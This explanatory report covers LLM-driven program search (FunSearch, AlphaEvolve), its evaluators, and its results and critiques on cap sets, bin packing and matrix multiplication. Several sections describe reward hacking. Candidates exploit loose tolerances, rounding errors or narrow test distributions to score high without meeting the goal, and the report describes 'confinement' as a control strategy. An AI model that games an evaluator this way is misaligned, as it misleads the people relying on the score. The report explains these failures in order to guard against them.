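# FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and other discovery systems driven by automatic evaluators

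## How a language model and a scoring program search together

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are systems that search for new algorithms and mathematical objects. In both, a large language model writes computer programs, and a second program, written by people, runs and scores each one. The model then receives the best-scoring programs as material for its next attempts. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published FunSearch in December 2023 and AlphaEvolve in May 2025. In *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*, Beyer (2026) announced on July 9 that every Google Cloud customer could now use AlphaEvolve. Programmers outside Google have written open-source systems that work the same way, such as OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve.

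In this report, the proposer is the language model, or mix of models, that writes candidates, and the evaluator is the human-written program that scores them. Scored candidates are stored in a program database. The system repeatedly varies the better candidates, scores the results and keeps the best. This method, called evolutionary search, is decades older than language models.

### Hard to solve, easy to check

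Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, explain the method with a puzzle about graphs, which are points joined by lines. The goal is to draw as many lines as possible between 50 points without making a triangle or a closed loop of four lines. Each of the 1,225 pairs of points can be joined or not, so the number of possible graphs has 369 digits. A computer can check any one of them in a moment by going through the 19,600 possible triangles, looking for two points that share two neighbors (which would make a loop of four), and counting the lines.

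*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes et al., 2023) introduced FunSearch for problems that, like this one, are "easy to evaluate" but "hard to solve". The search doesn't rely on the language model's claims, so it matters little that such models often state falsehoods with confidence. The model proposes a program, the program outputs a graph, and the scoring program checks the graph for triangles and counts its lines. A comment in the code claiming that the graph is the best possible doesn't change the count. A bad proposal wastes some computing time and is then discarded. FunSearch could therefore use a fast model instead of a better, slower one, and draw on the order of a million samples from it.

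Automatic evaluation protects the search only from errors the evaluator can detect. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) therefore claim too much when they write in *AlphaEvolve* that it lets the system "avoid any incorrect suggestions from the base LLM".

The search needs candidates that are easy to check, and it also needs a score that reflects small improvements. Romera-Paredes and colleagues considered theorem proving outside FunSearch's scope because they saw no clear way to score an incomplete proof.

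### One turn of the loop

The user of AlphaEvolve starts with a description of the problem in ordinary language, a first program that works, however crudely, and an evaluator. Comments in the first program mark the parts that the model may rewrite, and the rest stays fixed. The system then repeats a cycle that Novikov and colleagues write out in six lines of code:

1. Draw a parent program from the database, plus some other past programs as inspiration.
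2. Build a prompt from these programs, their scores and the user's instructions.
3. Send the prompt to the language model, which returns an edit to the parent.
4. Apply the edit, which gives a child program.
5. Run the evaluator on the child.
6. Store the child in the database with its scores.

The AlphaEvolve paper gives the example of a program that trains an image classifier. The prompt contains an earlier version with 79.6% accuracy, the current one with 86.2%, and a request for a new idea. The model generates a diagnosis, that the network is too small, and a set of edits, each pairing a passage to find in the code with its replacement. These edits enlarge the network and change the method that adjusts its weights. Step 5 tests whether the diagnosis was right.

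Users can add equations, code or whole research papers to the prompt. The model can also write some of its own instructions, which evolve in a separate database. Many cycles run at once, adding programs to the stock while the language model stays the same.

In 2025, AlphaEvolve used two of Google's Gemini models to propose candidates, a fast one for breadth and a strong one for depth, according to Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025). The current default for experiments created since October 26, 2026 is Gemini 4 Argon, according to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*. A run can now cover up to 100,000 candidates, though Google Cloud's *Experimentation best practices* suggests starting with about 100 and increasing to thousands for hard problems.

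### The evaluator as a function

Novikov and colleagues define the evaluator as a function *h* that takes a candidate *x* and returns a set of numbers:

*h*(*x*) = (*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₖ)

Higher scores are better by convention, so a user who wants short running times returns the time with a minus sign. The graph puzzle needs only one score. The function *h* runs the candidate, checks the resulting graph, and returns the number of lines if the graph obeys the rules or minus infinity if it breaks them. For other problems, *h* may train a neural network or time a piece of code on a particular chip. In the cloud product, customers write *h* and run it on machines they choose, and Google's service receives the scores.

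Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* tells users that code must compute the score, with no person judging candidates during the search. It also warns against using a language model's raw verdict as the live score, calling it slow, noisy and easy to game. For goals that people can recognize but cannot put in a formula, it suggests showing an expert pairs of outputs, recording which one the expert prefers, and fitting a statistical model to the choices. The fitted model then serves as *h*, a fixed program that only estimates the expert's taste.

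Many candidates fail outright, so running the full evaluation on every one would waste a lot of computation. AlphaEvolve can use a cascade, a series of increasingly difficult tests in which a candidate advances only if it did well enough on all the earlier ones. For example, a packing program might be tested on five circles before it is tested on 26. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* sorts the tests into three tiers: whether the code runs and is safe to run, whether its output is correct, and how well it performs.

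Google's advice on candidates that break a rule differs between two documents. *Quantify the optimization target* recommends a hard gate, which gives a wrong candidate a failing score however fast or efficient it is, and calls this the primary defense against gaming. *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends partial credit, so that a program passing four tests out of five scores 0.8 and the search can build on it. But a hard gate gives a near miss the same score as nonsense, and with partial credit, a candidate that breaks a rule can outscore one that keeps it if the gain in speed outweighs the penalty. The two approaches are compatible if partial credit guides the search and a hard check decides which program people use.

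### How the database keeps variety

A system that always built on its single best program would soon get stuck at a point where every small edit lowers the score, even though it could reach a much better program by going through a few worse ones. FunSearch guards against this by splitting its database into separate populations, called islands. Each island starts with a copy of the user's first program, and each prompt draws its examples from only one island, so the islands develop different programs. In the setup Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe, the system ranks the islands by their best program every four hours, deletes all the programs in the lower half of the islands, and restarts each of those with the top program from a randomly chosen surviving island.

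Within an island, FunSearch groups together the programs that have identical scores on every test input. It picks group *i* with probability

*P*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ/*T*)

where *s*ᵢ is the group's overall score, for example its mean, and *T* is a "temperature" that sets how strongly the draw favors high scores. Suppose two groups score 10 and 12. At *T* = 2 the better group is about 2.7 times as likely to come up, and at *T* = 0.5 about 55 times. The temperature falls as the island fills and then jumps back to its starting value, so the search alternates between roaming and pressing its best lead. Inside a group, shorter programs have better odds.

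AlphaEvolve combines islands with ideas from MAP-Elites, an older algorithm that sorts programs into a grid by their traits and keeps the best one in each cell. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as example traits. A short, simple program then competes with others like it, so it can survive even when longer programs score higher. When the evaluator returns several scores, the cloud version also keeps the best program for each score, along with the Pareto frontier. A program is on the frontier if no other program does at least as well on every score and better on at least one.

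### What evolves

The user also has to decide what a candidate is. A geometry problem from Google Cloud's beginner tutorial illustrates the options well. The goal is to place 26 non-overlapping circles in a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible.

The model could edit the object itself, here a list of 78 numbers giving each circle's position and radius. It could instead write a program that builds the packing by a rule, such as placing one circle in the center and rings of circles around it. FunSearch works this way, and so does the tutorial's first program. Or the model could write a program that searches for a packing. This program receives the best packing so far and a fixed amount of time (1,000 seconds in one of Novikov and colleagues' examples), and its score is that of the best packing it finds in that time.

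Novikov and colleagues suspect that programs that build an object directly suit highly symmetric objects, which have short descriptions, and that programs that search for an object suit irregular ones. Georgiev and colleagues, who call the second approach "search mode", give another reason to use it. One call to a language model takes vastly more computation than moving one circle slightly, but a single call that produces a good search program can lead to millions of trials that each take little computation.

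The choice also changes what the evaluator has to test. If the goal is a packing, people can check the packing itself and discard the program that found it, so it doesn't matter whether that program is readable. A program for daily use, such as one that assigns jobs to computers, has to work on all the inputs it will later receive, but the evaluator can test only some of them.

### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

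Novikov and colleagues compare their system with its predecessor as follows.

| | FunSearch (2023) | AlphaEvolve (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Code that evolves | One Python function, up to 10–20 lines | Whole files in any language, up to hundreds of lines |
| Model samples | Millions | Thousands |
| Evaluation of one candidate | At most 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, in parallel, on specialized chips |
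| Scores | One | Several at once |
| Language model | Small, with no benefit from larger ones | Benefits from the strongest available |
| Prompt | Earlier programs | Earlier programs, background and feedback |

The table is the developers' own summary of typical behavior on different tasks. Their matrix multiplication tests of what each part of the loop contributes are more direct evidence. Still, the rows on samples and evaluation time are related, because AlphaEvolve can use slow evaluators when it needs so few samples. A million candidates at 20 minutes each would take 38 years of processor time, while a thousand at 100 hours each, which Novikov and colleagues consider feasible, would take about 11 years.

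That opened the method to problems where scoring means training a model or timing code on real hardware. It also brought in evaluators that measure or estimate, and a program can more easily get an undeserved high score from these than from a count of lines in a graph. Novikov and colleagues found that using several scores helps even a user who cares about only one, perhaps because programs that are good in different ways give the model more varied examples. The scale has kept growing, and Google now advises customers to stay under 4,000 to 5,000 lines of code. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* lists FunSearch as "legacy".

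### When the score and the goal differ

The tutorial's evaluator for the 26 circles adds up the radii and returns minus infinity if any circles overlap or leave the square. Without the overlap check, the winning candidate would stack all 26 circles on top of one another, each with radius 0.5, and score 13. The mistake would be obvious because AlphaEvolve's record for a valid packing is 2.6358.

A smaller mistake in the scoring program is harder to notice. Suppose the program allows for rounding errors by letting circles overlap or stick out by up to 0.001. Someone could then add 0.0005 to every radius in the record packing, and the overlaps would be too small to see in a drawing. The additions would raise the score by 0.013, about seven times the margin by which AlphaEvolve beat the previous record of 2.6340.

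The intended goal is what the people running a search want, here a packing with no overlaps at all. A misspecification is a difference between that goal and what the evaluator rewards. An exploit is a candidate that scores high because of the misspecification rather than because it serves the goal. An exploit can arise without the model intending to cheat. The loop keeps whatever scores highest, so over thousands of candidates, an edit that happens to benefit from the misspecification will survive and other edits will build on it.

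Google Cloud's tutorial keeps the scoring code outside the part that the model may rewrite. This stops a candidate from deleting the overlap rule, but not from exploiting a rule that is too loose, so the tutorial overstates the protection when it says that the search can improve a program "without gaming the metric". Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* acknowledges that a search may exploit weaknesses such as rounding quirks and leaked test data. Its remedies include hiding the scoring code from the model and testing the winners on held-out data, which the search never used.

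Writing an evaluator without such gaps can be slow even for specialists. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months discovering constraints they had not known to write down. According to InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026), missing a constraint in software typically produces fast code with subtle errors that the tests do not catch.

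The same arrangement might let people use AI systems more capable than they are. Under a policy called confinement, they would use a powerful search only on problems with a written evaluator, and accept only outputs that pass it. They would then rely on a check they wrote themselves, and would not need to trust the AI that proposes the outputs.

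## FunSearch on cap sets and bin packing

Confinement relies heavily on the evaluator, so it matters how much a good score proves. Romera-Paredes and colleagues tried FunSearch on two main problems in 2023. In the cap set problem, a score of 512 proves that a set of 512 points with the required property exists. In online bin packing, a good score showed only that a rule worked well on one kind of data, and the same rule could do very badly on other kinds.

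### What a cap set is

The cap set problem concerns points with *n* coordinates, each equal to 0, 1 or 2, with addition modulo 3, so that 1 + 2 = 0. Three different points lie on a line if their sum is zero in every coordinate, which happens when their values in each coordinate are all the same or all different. A cap set is a set of points with no three on a line, and the problem is to find the largest one for each *n*.

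In two dimensions there are nine points, arranged in a 3-by-3 grid. The points (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set. None of them has a coordinate equal to 2, so any three on a line would have to agree in both coordinates, which would make them the same point.

Five points are always too many. Each row of the grid is a line and can hold at most two of the five, so the rows must hold two, two and one. Call the single point *P*. Three lines besides its row pass through *P*, and together they cover the six points in the other two rows. The other four chosen points are among those six, so two of them must lie on the same line through *P*.

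Mathematicians know the exact maximum size of a cap set only up to six dimensions, where it is 112. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points, and the largest cap set known before FunSearch had 496.

### Building a set from priorities

The language model did not write out sets of points. The researchers wrote a "greedy" builder, which always takes the best-looking option available, and the model rewrote only a function that gives each point a number, its priority. The builder works as follows:

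1. Compute the priority of every point.
2. Add the available point with the highest priority, breaking ties in dictionary order.
3. For each point already in the set, find the third point on the line through it and the new point, and cross that third point out.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no points are left.

The score is the number of points in the finished set. FunSearch began with a function that gives every point priority 0, so the builder goes through the points in dictionary order. In two dimensions it takes (0,0) and (0,1), crosses out (0,2), takes (1,0) and (1,1), and has then crossed out every other point. In any dimension it ends up with exactly the points that have no coordinate equal to 2, so in eight dimensions the score is 2⁸ = 256.

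The best evolved function doubled that to 512 points. It compares coordinates at matching distances from the two ends of the list. Romera-Paredes and colleagues used this clue to build the set without search, from four groups of 128 points. The result resembles the known 112-point set in six dimensions.

Only 4 of 140 runs reached 512. The researchers estimated the cost of a related experiment with two million samples at $800 to $1,400 on Google Cloud.

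### Why a false result cannot get through

The design is correct by construction because the builder crosses out forbidden points itself. Any priority function, even one that assigns numbers at random, produces a valid cap set, and only the set's size varies. The evaluator is exact because it works with whole numbers and does no rounding or sampling. It has no tolerance for a candidate to exploit, unlike the loose overlap rule in the circle-packing example. The score is the size of the set, which is what the researchers wanted to increase.

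A bug in the builder could still spoil a run, but a false claim would not go undetected for long. The 512 points form 130,816 pairs, and anyone can write a short program that finds the third point on the line through each pair and confirms that it is not in the set. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) accordingly classes the claim among the statements of arithmetic that a finite computation can settle. Whether a set of 513 points exists is a much harder question, which FunSearch's evaluator does not address.

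### The growth rate

Mathematicians care more about how fast the maximum grows with the dimension. If *c*ₙ is the size of the largest cap set in *n* dimensions, the growth rate is the number that *c*ₙ^(1/*n*) approaches as *n* increases. Pairing every point of one cap set with every point of another produces a larger cap set, so any single cap set gives a lower bound on the growth rate. The record 512-point set in eight dimensions gives a bound of 512^(1/8), about 2.181, which does not improve on the 2.196 from the old 112-point set.

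Better bounds come from admissible sets, collections of vectors that describe how to join small cap sets into large ones. Fred Tyrrell had used one, with help from a SAT solver (a program that solves large logical puzzles), to reach a bound of 2.2180. FunSearch evolved a priority function for building admissible sets, and its best result in 12 dimensions raised the bound to 2.2184.

The researchers then read the function's code and noticed that it treated the 12 coordinates as four groups of three, and that rotating the coordinates within a group left the admissible set unchanged. They restricted the search to sets with this symmetry, which made it small enough to reach 24 dimensions. There, FunSearch found a set of 237,984 vectors that gives a lower bound of 2.2202. The best upper bound is about 2.755.

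To make the 12-dimensional function easier to read, Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran FunSearch again with a different score, which subtracted a tiny penalty for every high-priority vector the builder rejected. Unlike set size, the penalty relied on a guess, that a function needing fewer corrections would be easier for a person to understand. It did help them see the symmetry, which they then checked directly on the set.

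### Evolving a packing rule

In online bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each must be placed in a bin before the next arrives. The goal is to use as few bins as possible. The standard rules are first fit, which uses the first bin with enough room, and best fit, which uses the fullest bin with enough room. FunSearch started from best fit and evolved a function that gives each bin a priority. The item goes into the bin with the highest priority.

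Again the model controlled only the priorities, so bad code could waste bins but not overfill them. The score, however, was an average over a set of generated sample problems. For each problem, it was the percentage by which the number of bins used exceeded a lower bound on the number a perfect packing would need.

In one experiment the bins held 150 units, and item sizes were uniform, meaning that every size from 20 to 100 was equally likely. The training data were 20 problems of 120 items each. The researchers picked winners on 20 separate problems, since the best of many programs on a small sample may just be lucky. They then tested on four public collections. In a second experiment the bins held 100 units, and item sizes followed a Weibull distribution, here a roughly bell-shaped curve, which the researchers chose because it resembles many real scheduling problems. Romera-Paredes and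 colleagues report these percentages of excess bins:

| Test data | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 120 items | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| Uniform, 250 items | 6.45% | 6.06% | 4.19% |
| Uniform, 500 items | 5.74% | 5.37% | 3.11% |
| Uniform, 1,000 items | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull, 5,000 items | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Weibull, 10,000 items | 4.20% | 3.90% | 0.32% |
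| Weibull, 100,000 items | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

A thousand items with uniformly distributed sizes fill about 400 bins if packed perfectly. Best fit uses about 420 bins, and FunSearch's rule uses about 410. All ten runs on Weibull data also beat best fit, so the gains were repeatable.

The rule for uniform items is a list of thresholds. In effect, it puts an item into a bin if at most 7 units would be left over. Otherwise it picks a bin that would have more than 21 units left, opening a new one if necessary. Suppose an item of size 60 arrives and the only open bin has 75 units free. Best fit would put it there and leave 15 units, which no later item can use because the smallest has size 20. The evolved rule opens a new bin and saves the 75 units for an item that nearly fills them.

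### The same rules on other data

The search did not use the test items, but they came from the same distributions as the training items. The tests could therefore show whether a rule had memorized its training problems, but not whether it depended on the distribution. Romera-Paredes and colleagues excluded functions that used the number of bins, because a rule trained on 5,000 items had to work for other quantities too, but they had no similar safeguard for item sizes.

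*Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025) reports a much broader test of ten rules on 6,064 problems from 12 collections, with bin capacities from 50 to more than a million. Three of the rules came from FunSearch, two came from a similar system called Evolution of Heuristics, and people designed the other five.

Best fit came first, using on average 5.85% more bins than the total size of the items requires. FunSearch's Weibull rule came last, with an average excess of 113.21%. It was the worst of the ten on every collection, including one of Weibull items with different parameters. But on 5,000 items from its original distribution, Sim and colleagues measured an excess of only 0.69%, against 4.14% for best fit.

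FunSearch's threshold rule for uniform items did much better and came second overall, probably because almost any placement in a bin of many thousands of units leaves more than 21 units free. The rule then gives nearly all bins the same priority and takes the first one, so it behaves like first fit.

Sim and colleagues also tuned the numerical constants in the evolved rules, which changed average performance by at most 2.5%. They suggest that the rules are too specialized for any amount of tuning to help. Their experiment is weak evidence for that, because they tuned the constants on items from the original distributions rather than the new data.

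Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, found that even on its own uniform distribution, the threshold rule used more bins than best fit when there were fewer than about 90 items. The rule holds space open for a close match, which helps only if enough items are still to come. The training problems had 120 items, not far above 90, which may be why the gain in the first row of the table is so small.

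Herrmann and Pallez then reduced the evolved rules to a simple one with two thresholds, *a* and *b*:

1. If the item would leave at most *a* units in some bin, use the fullest such bin.
2. Otherwise, use a bin that would have at least *b* units left.
3. If there is none, open a new bin.

With *a* = 5 and *b* = 24, the simple rule beat FunSearch's rule for uniform items by 0.71% on average. A variant beat the Weibull rule by 0.12%. When they chose new thresholds for each distribution, the simple rule also beat best fit and the evolved rules on the other uniform and Weibull distributions they tried. All their experiments ran within minutes on a laptop.

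Herrmann and Pallez argue that FunSearch's result was therefore not a "mathematical discovery". Nobody seems to have studied these particular distributions before, so beating best fit on them did not settle an established problem, and the Weibull rule's code was so opaque that they had to work out its behavior by experiment. Their objection to the FunSearch paper's title seems right, but they seem to understate slightly what the search achieved. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had already described the main idea in words, which is to use the tightest bin only when the fit is very close. Herrmann and Pallez also concede that knowing a better rule existed may have helped them find theirs.

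The evaluator was misspecified if the goal was a generally good packing rule, because the score rewarded performance on one distribution. In that case the Weibull rule was an exploit, even though the scoring code had no bug and all the packings were valid. But a company whose items always follow the same distribution might want exactly such a rule, and Google later evolved one for the jobs in its own data centers. Romera-Paredes and colleagues predicted that "automatically tailored algorithms" would become common. They also presented the result as a better heuristic for online bin packing in general, but their data support it only as a tailored algorithm.

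### Ernest Davis's criticism

In *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, Ernest Davis (2024), a computer scientist at New York University, reviewed the FunSearch paper within a month of its publication. He found the mathematics moderately interesting and the publicity unwarranted. *Technology Review* had reported that Google DeepMind used a language model to "crack a famous unsolved problem". Davis is right about the publicity, since the cap set problem remains unsolved. FunSearch raised a lower bound by 0.0022, leaving it more than 0.5 below the upper bound, as the FunSearch paper acknowledged.

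Davis also objects that nobody told the model what problem it was working on. It received two priority functions and a request for a third, about a million times. Its success is therefore no measure of how well it understands mathematics, and even a superhuman mathematician could not have used their abilities in its place.

This is slightly overstated. The researchers' starting function included a one-line description mentioning the cap set, though the prompts left out the builder and the scoring code. The model also contributed more than random variation. When Romera-Paredes and colleagues replaced it with random edits, none of more than 50 million programs came within 240 vectors of a complete 3,003-vector admissible set. FunSearch completed that set in two runs out of five. Davis himself remarks on how quickly it reached good solutions.

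Still, he is right that the design made little use of the knowledge a model might contain, a weakness that AlphaEvolve's fuller prompts address. But the model's lack of knowledge is encouraging for confinement, because it doesn't make the 512-point set any less certain.

Davis also asks which other problems the team tried and whether it reported only the successes. The paper gives failure rates for runs but no list of abandoned problems. This gap doesn't affect the cap set result, because a valid set of 512 points stays valid however many other searches failed. But without such a list, readers can't tell from the published results how often the method works.

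Davis expected FunSearch to be among the "most niche and least promising" ways of applying AI to mathematics. That forecast now looks wrong about the general method, given AlphaEvolve's later results with it. He did find one part of the project noteworthy, in which the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg read the evolved code, saw the symmetry and redirected the search. Davis gives Ellenberg nearly all the credit for this, but notes that it depended on FunSearch producing code that people can read.

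### Work since 2023

The FunSearch paper had 1,498 citations by June 2026, according to Herrmann and Pallez. When they looked through the citing papers in October 2025, they found several improved search systems but no work that built on the evolved packing rules. The newer systems mostly repeated the original test, comparing their rules with best fit on the same Weibull distribution. *Beyond Average Performance* (2026) instead groups problems by type and evolves specialized algorithms for them, using packing data with uniform, Weibull and two-peaked item sizes.

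*X-evolve* (Zhai, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of model calls the search needs. The model writes a program with several options at marked places, and an ordinary search then tries combinations without calling the model again. One such program covered about 10¹⁵ variants. X-evolve matched the 512-point cap set and raised the growth-rate bound to 2.2203. Zhai and colleagues say it can need up to 100 times fewer model calls than earlier methods. Part of this reduction may come from a hint, since they told the model to look at coordinates in mirrored positions, the pattern that FunSearch had found without being told.

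New mathematical constructions have since produced larger improvements. Hametner and Tyrrell (2026), in *Beating Product Constructions for Linear Equations Over Finite Fields*, proved that combining a single cap set only with copies of itself can never give the true growth rate. A search for larger cap sets could therefore keep improving the bound in this way without ever reaching the true rate.

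*A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets* (Lu, November 2026) raised the bound to 2.2292, from the 2.22175 that Eric Naslund had announced. This increase is more than three times as large as FunSearch's. The construction starts from a 9-point cap set in three dimensions and a family of 352 sets that Deuber, Erdős and colleagues had published, and it does not use FunSearch's admissible sets. A computer confirms the final bound by comparing whole numbers exactly.

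## Multiplying small matrices with fewer steps

In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and computers multiply them constantly for uses such as graphics and AI. As with a cap set, a short program can check such a method exactly. But the score counted only multiplications, and the value of the result also depends on which numbers the method works for, whether it extends to larger matrices, and how much other arithmetic it needs.

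### Strassen's seven products

Each entry of the product *C* = *AB* combines a row of *A* with a column of *B*. For 2 by 2 matrices, *c*₁₂ = *a*₁₁*b*₁₂ + *a*₁₂*b*₂₂. The other three entries also take two multiplications each, which makes eight. Strassen's method takes seven. Moran, Schwartz and Yuan (2026), in *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication*, write out its products, which contribute to the answer as follows:

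| Product | Where it goes |
|---|---|
| *p*₁ = (*a*₁₁ + *a*₂₂)(*b*₁₁ + *b*₂₂) | added to *c*₁₁ and *c*₂₂ |
| *p*₂ = (*a*₂₁ + *a*₂₂)*b*₁₁ | added to *c*₂₁, subtracted from *c*₂₂ |
| *p*₃ = *a*₁₁(*b*₁₂ − *b*₂₂) | added to *c*₁₂ and *c*₂₂ |
| *p*₄ = *a*₂₂(*b*₂₁ − *b*₁₁) | added to *c*₁₁ and *c*₂₁ |
| *p*₅ = (*a*₁₁ + *a*₁₂)*b*₂₂ | added to *c*₁₂, subtracted from *c*₁₁ |
| *p*₆ = (*a*₂₁ − *a*₁₁)(*b*₁₁ + *b*₁₂) | added to *c*₂₂ |
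| *p*₇ = (*a*₁₂ − *a*₂₂)(*b*₂₁ + *b*₂₂) | added to *c*₁₁ |

For example, *p*₃ + *p*₅ = *a*₁₁*b*₁₂ − *a*₁₁*b*₂₂ + *a*₁₁*b*₂₂ + *a*₁₂*b*₂₂. The two middle terms cancel and leave *c*₁₂.

Strassen's method saves one multiplication but needs 18 additions and subtractions instead of four. The trade is worthwhile when the entries are themselves large matrices, because adding two large matrices takes far less work than multiplying them. A 4 by 4 matrix, for instance, can be treated as a 2 by 2 arrangement of 2 by 2 blocks. The method multiplies two such matrices with seven block products, each of which takes seven ordinary multiplications, for a total of 49.

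Repeating the split *k* times handles matrices with *n* = 2ᵏ rows and takes 7ᵏ multiplications, which equals *n* raised to the power log₂ 7 (about 2.807). Likewise, a method that multiplies 4 by 4 matrices with *r* multiplications gives the exponent log₄ *r*, which is about 2.807 for 49 multiplications and 2.792 for 48. The difference grows with matrix size. At 4,096 rows, the 49-multiplication method takes 13.8 billion multiplications and the 48-multiplication method takes 12.2 billion, about 12% fewer.

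### A sum of simple terms

Searching for such a method is easier to automate when the problem is written as a tensor, which here means an array of numbers with rows, columns and depth. For 2 by 2 matrices, the tensor *T* has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 cells, one for each combination of an entry from *A*, one from *B* and one from *C*. A cell contains 1 if the product of the entries from *A* and *B* is one of the terms added to give the entry of *C*, and 0 otherwise.

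Each of Strassen's products corresponds to three lists of four coefficients. With the entries in the order 11, 12, 21, 22, the lists for *p*₅ are *u* = (1, 1, 0, 0) for *A*, *v* = (0, 0, 0, 1) for *B* and *w* = (−1, 1, 0, 0) for *C*. Multiplying one number from each list fills a whole three-way array, and this array is a simple term. The method is correct exactly when its terms add up to *T*:

Σₜ *u*ₜ(*i*) *v*ₜ(*j*) *w*ₜ(*k*) = *T*(*i*, *j*, *k*) for every *i*, *j* and *k*

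For example, the cell for *a*₁₂, *b*₂₂ and *c*₁₁ should contain 0 because *a*₁₂*b*₂₂ is not part of *c*₁₁. The term for *p*₅ adds −1 to that cell, the term for *p*₇ adds +1, and the other five terms add 0.

Mathematicians call such a sum a tensor decomposition and the conditions on its coefficients the Brent equations. The number of terms equals the number of multiplications, so a shorter sum gives a faster method. For 4 by 4 matrices and 48 terms, there are 4,096 equations in 2,304 unknown coefficients. Solving them is very hard, but a computer can check a proposed solution almost instantly.

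### What AlphaEvolve evolved

AlphaEvolve's candidates were programs that searched for the coefficients. The first program used a standard gradient method, which starts from random coefficients, measures how far the sum of the terms is from *T*, and repeatedly nudges every coefficient in the direction that reduces the error.

The evaluator ran each program on a set of matrix sizes, from several random starting points. Novikov and colleagues scored each program by the lowest number of terms it reached for each size and by the share of starting points from which it reached that number. Including the share meant a program could score higher by becoming more reliable, even before it found a sum with fewer terms.

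A gradient method produces coefficients such as 0.4998, and sums that nearly equal *T*. A near match does not guarantee that an exact sum of the same length exists, because sums of a given length can approximate some arrays arbitrarily closely without ever equalling them. If the evaluator had tolerated small errors, candidates could have exploited this, as in the circle-packing example. The evaluator therefore rounded every coefficient to the nearest multiple of 0.5 and required the sum to equal *T* exactly. Computers store these multiples exactly, so the check had no rounding errors to exploit. Candidates did exploit rounding errors in some evaluators that Google DeepMind used for other problems.

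The rounding also makes the evaluator reject valid methods that need thirds or square roots, although the evaluator still cannot accept a wrong method. Moran and colleagues discuss a published method for larger matrices that uses coefficients involving √161 and would have failed the test as written.

The white paper shows changes to the search program that accumulated over 15 mutations. The model changed the rule for adjusting the coefficients and made the starting values smaller. It added random noise to the coefficients, their adjustments and the target array to keep the program from settling on a solution too early. It also added a penalty for coefficients far from whole or half numbers, with a weight that starts at zero and can rise during the run. This lets the program find an approximate solution before it moves toward values that still work after rounding.

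One of these penalties seems to contain a mistake. The coefficients are complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part (a multiple of the square root of −1). The penalty measures how far each part is from a multiple of one half but counts only the smaller distance, so it can be zero even when the other part is far from such a multiple. This may slow the search, but it cannot make the evaluator accept a false result.

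AlphaEvolve reduced the number of multiplications for 14 combinations of sizes:

| Sizes | Before | AlphaEvolve | Sizes | Before | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×4 by 4×5 | 33 | 32 | 3×5 by 5×6 | 70 | 68 |
| 2×4 by 4×7 | 46 | 45 | 3×5 by 5×7 | 82 | 80 |
| 2×4 by 4×8 | 52 | 51 | 4×4 by 4×4 | 49 | 48 |
| 2×5 by 5×6 | 48 | 47 | 4×4 by 4×5 | 62 | 61 |
| 3×4 by 4×6 | 56 | 54 | 4×4 by 4×7 | 87 | 85 |
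| 3×4 by 4×7 | 66 | 63 | 4×4 by 4×8 | 98 | 96 |
| 3×4 by 4×8 | 75 | 74 | 4×5 by 5×6 | 93 | 90 |

The "before" column lists the best earlier results as reported by Novikov and colleagues. For some sizes, they got better results by adding their own ideas to the starting program, but the 4 by 4 result came from a simple starting program. That program already used complex numbers, so the researchers, not the model, chose to include them in the search.

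### The claim of a first improvement in 56 years

Novikov and colleagues call the 48-multiplication method the first improvement in 56 years on Strassen's method in this setting. This claim is probably wrong, even with the two conditions it needs.

One condition is that the method must work recursively. For ordinary numbers, the following identity has the same effect as two multiplications:

*x*₁*y*₁ + *x*₂*y*₂ = (*x*₁ + *y*₂)(*x*₂ + *y*₁) − *x*₁*x*₂ − *y*₁*y*₂

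The right side has three multiplications, but *x*₁*x*₂ depends only on a row of *A* and *y*₁*y*₂ only on a column of *B*, so a program can compute each once and reuse it. For 4 by 4 matrices, this takes 32 multiplications for the entries, 8 for the rows and 8 for the columns, which is also 48. However, the identity assumes that *x*₂*y*₂ equals *y*₂*x*₂, which is true of numbers but not of matrices, so the trick fails when the entries are blocks. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that methods with fewer than 49 multiplications existed, but exclude them because they cannot be applied recursively.

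The other condition is the number system used. Strassen's method works in all number systems. In 2022, AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system, found a recursive method with 47 multiplications, but it works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. AlphaEvolve's method works for complex numbers, which include the real numbers, but not modulo 2, because it requires dividing by 2, which is impossible there.

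Even with both conditions, there was an earlier result. *Semi-analytical solution of Brent equations* (Kaporin, 2024) lists a 48-multiplication scheme for 4 by 4 matrices and a 32-multiplication scheme for 2×4 by 4×5, another of AlphaEvolve's 14 improvements. Kaporin solved the equations with a numerical least-squares method and no language model. The 48-multiplication scheme has complex coefficients, and a document cited in the paper describes it as exact "up to the floating point tolerance", which AlphaEvolve's evaluator would not have accepted as proof. Moran and colleagues nevertheless treat the scheme as genuine. Kaporin therefore seems to have reached 48 multiplications before AlphaEvolve, whose scheme seems to be the first with simple exact coefficients.

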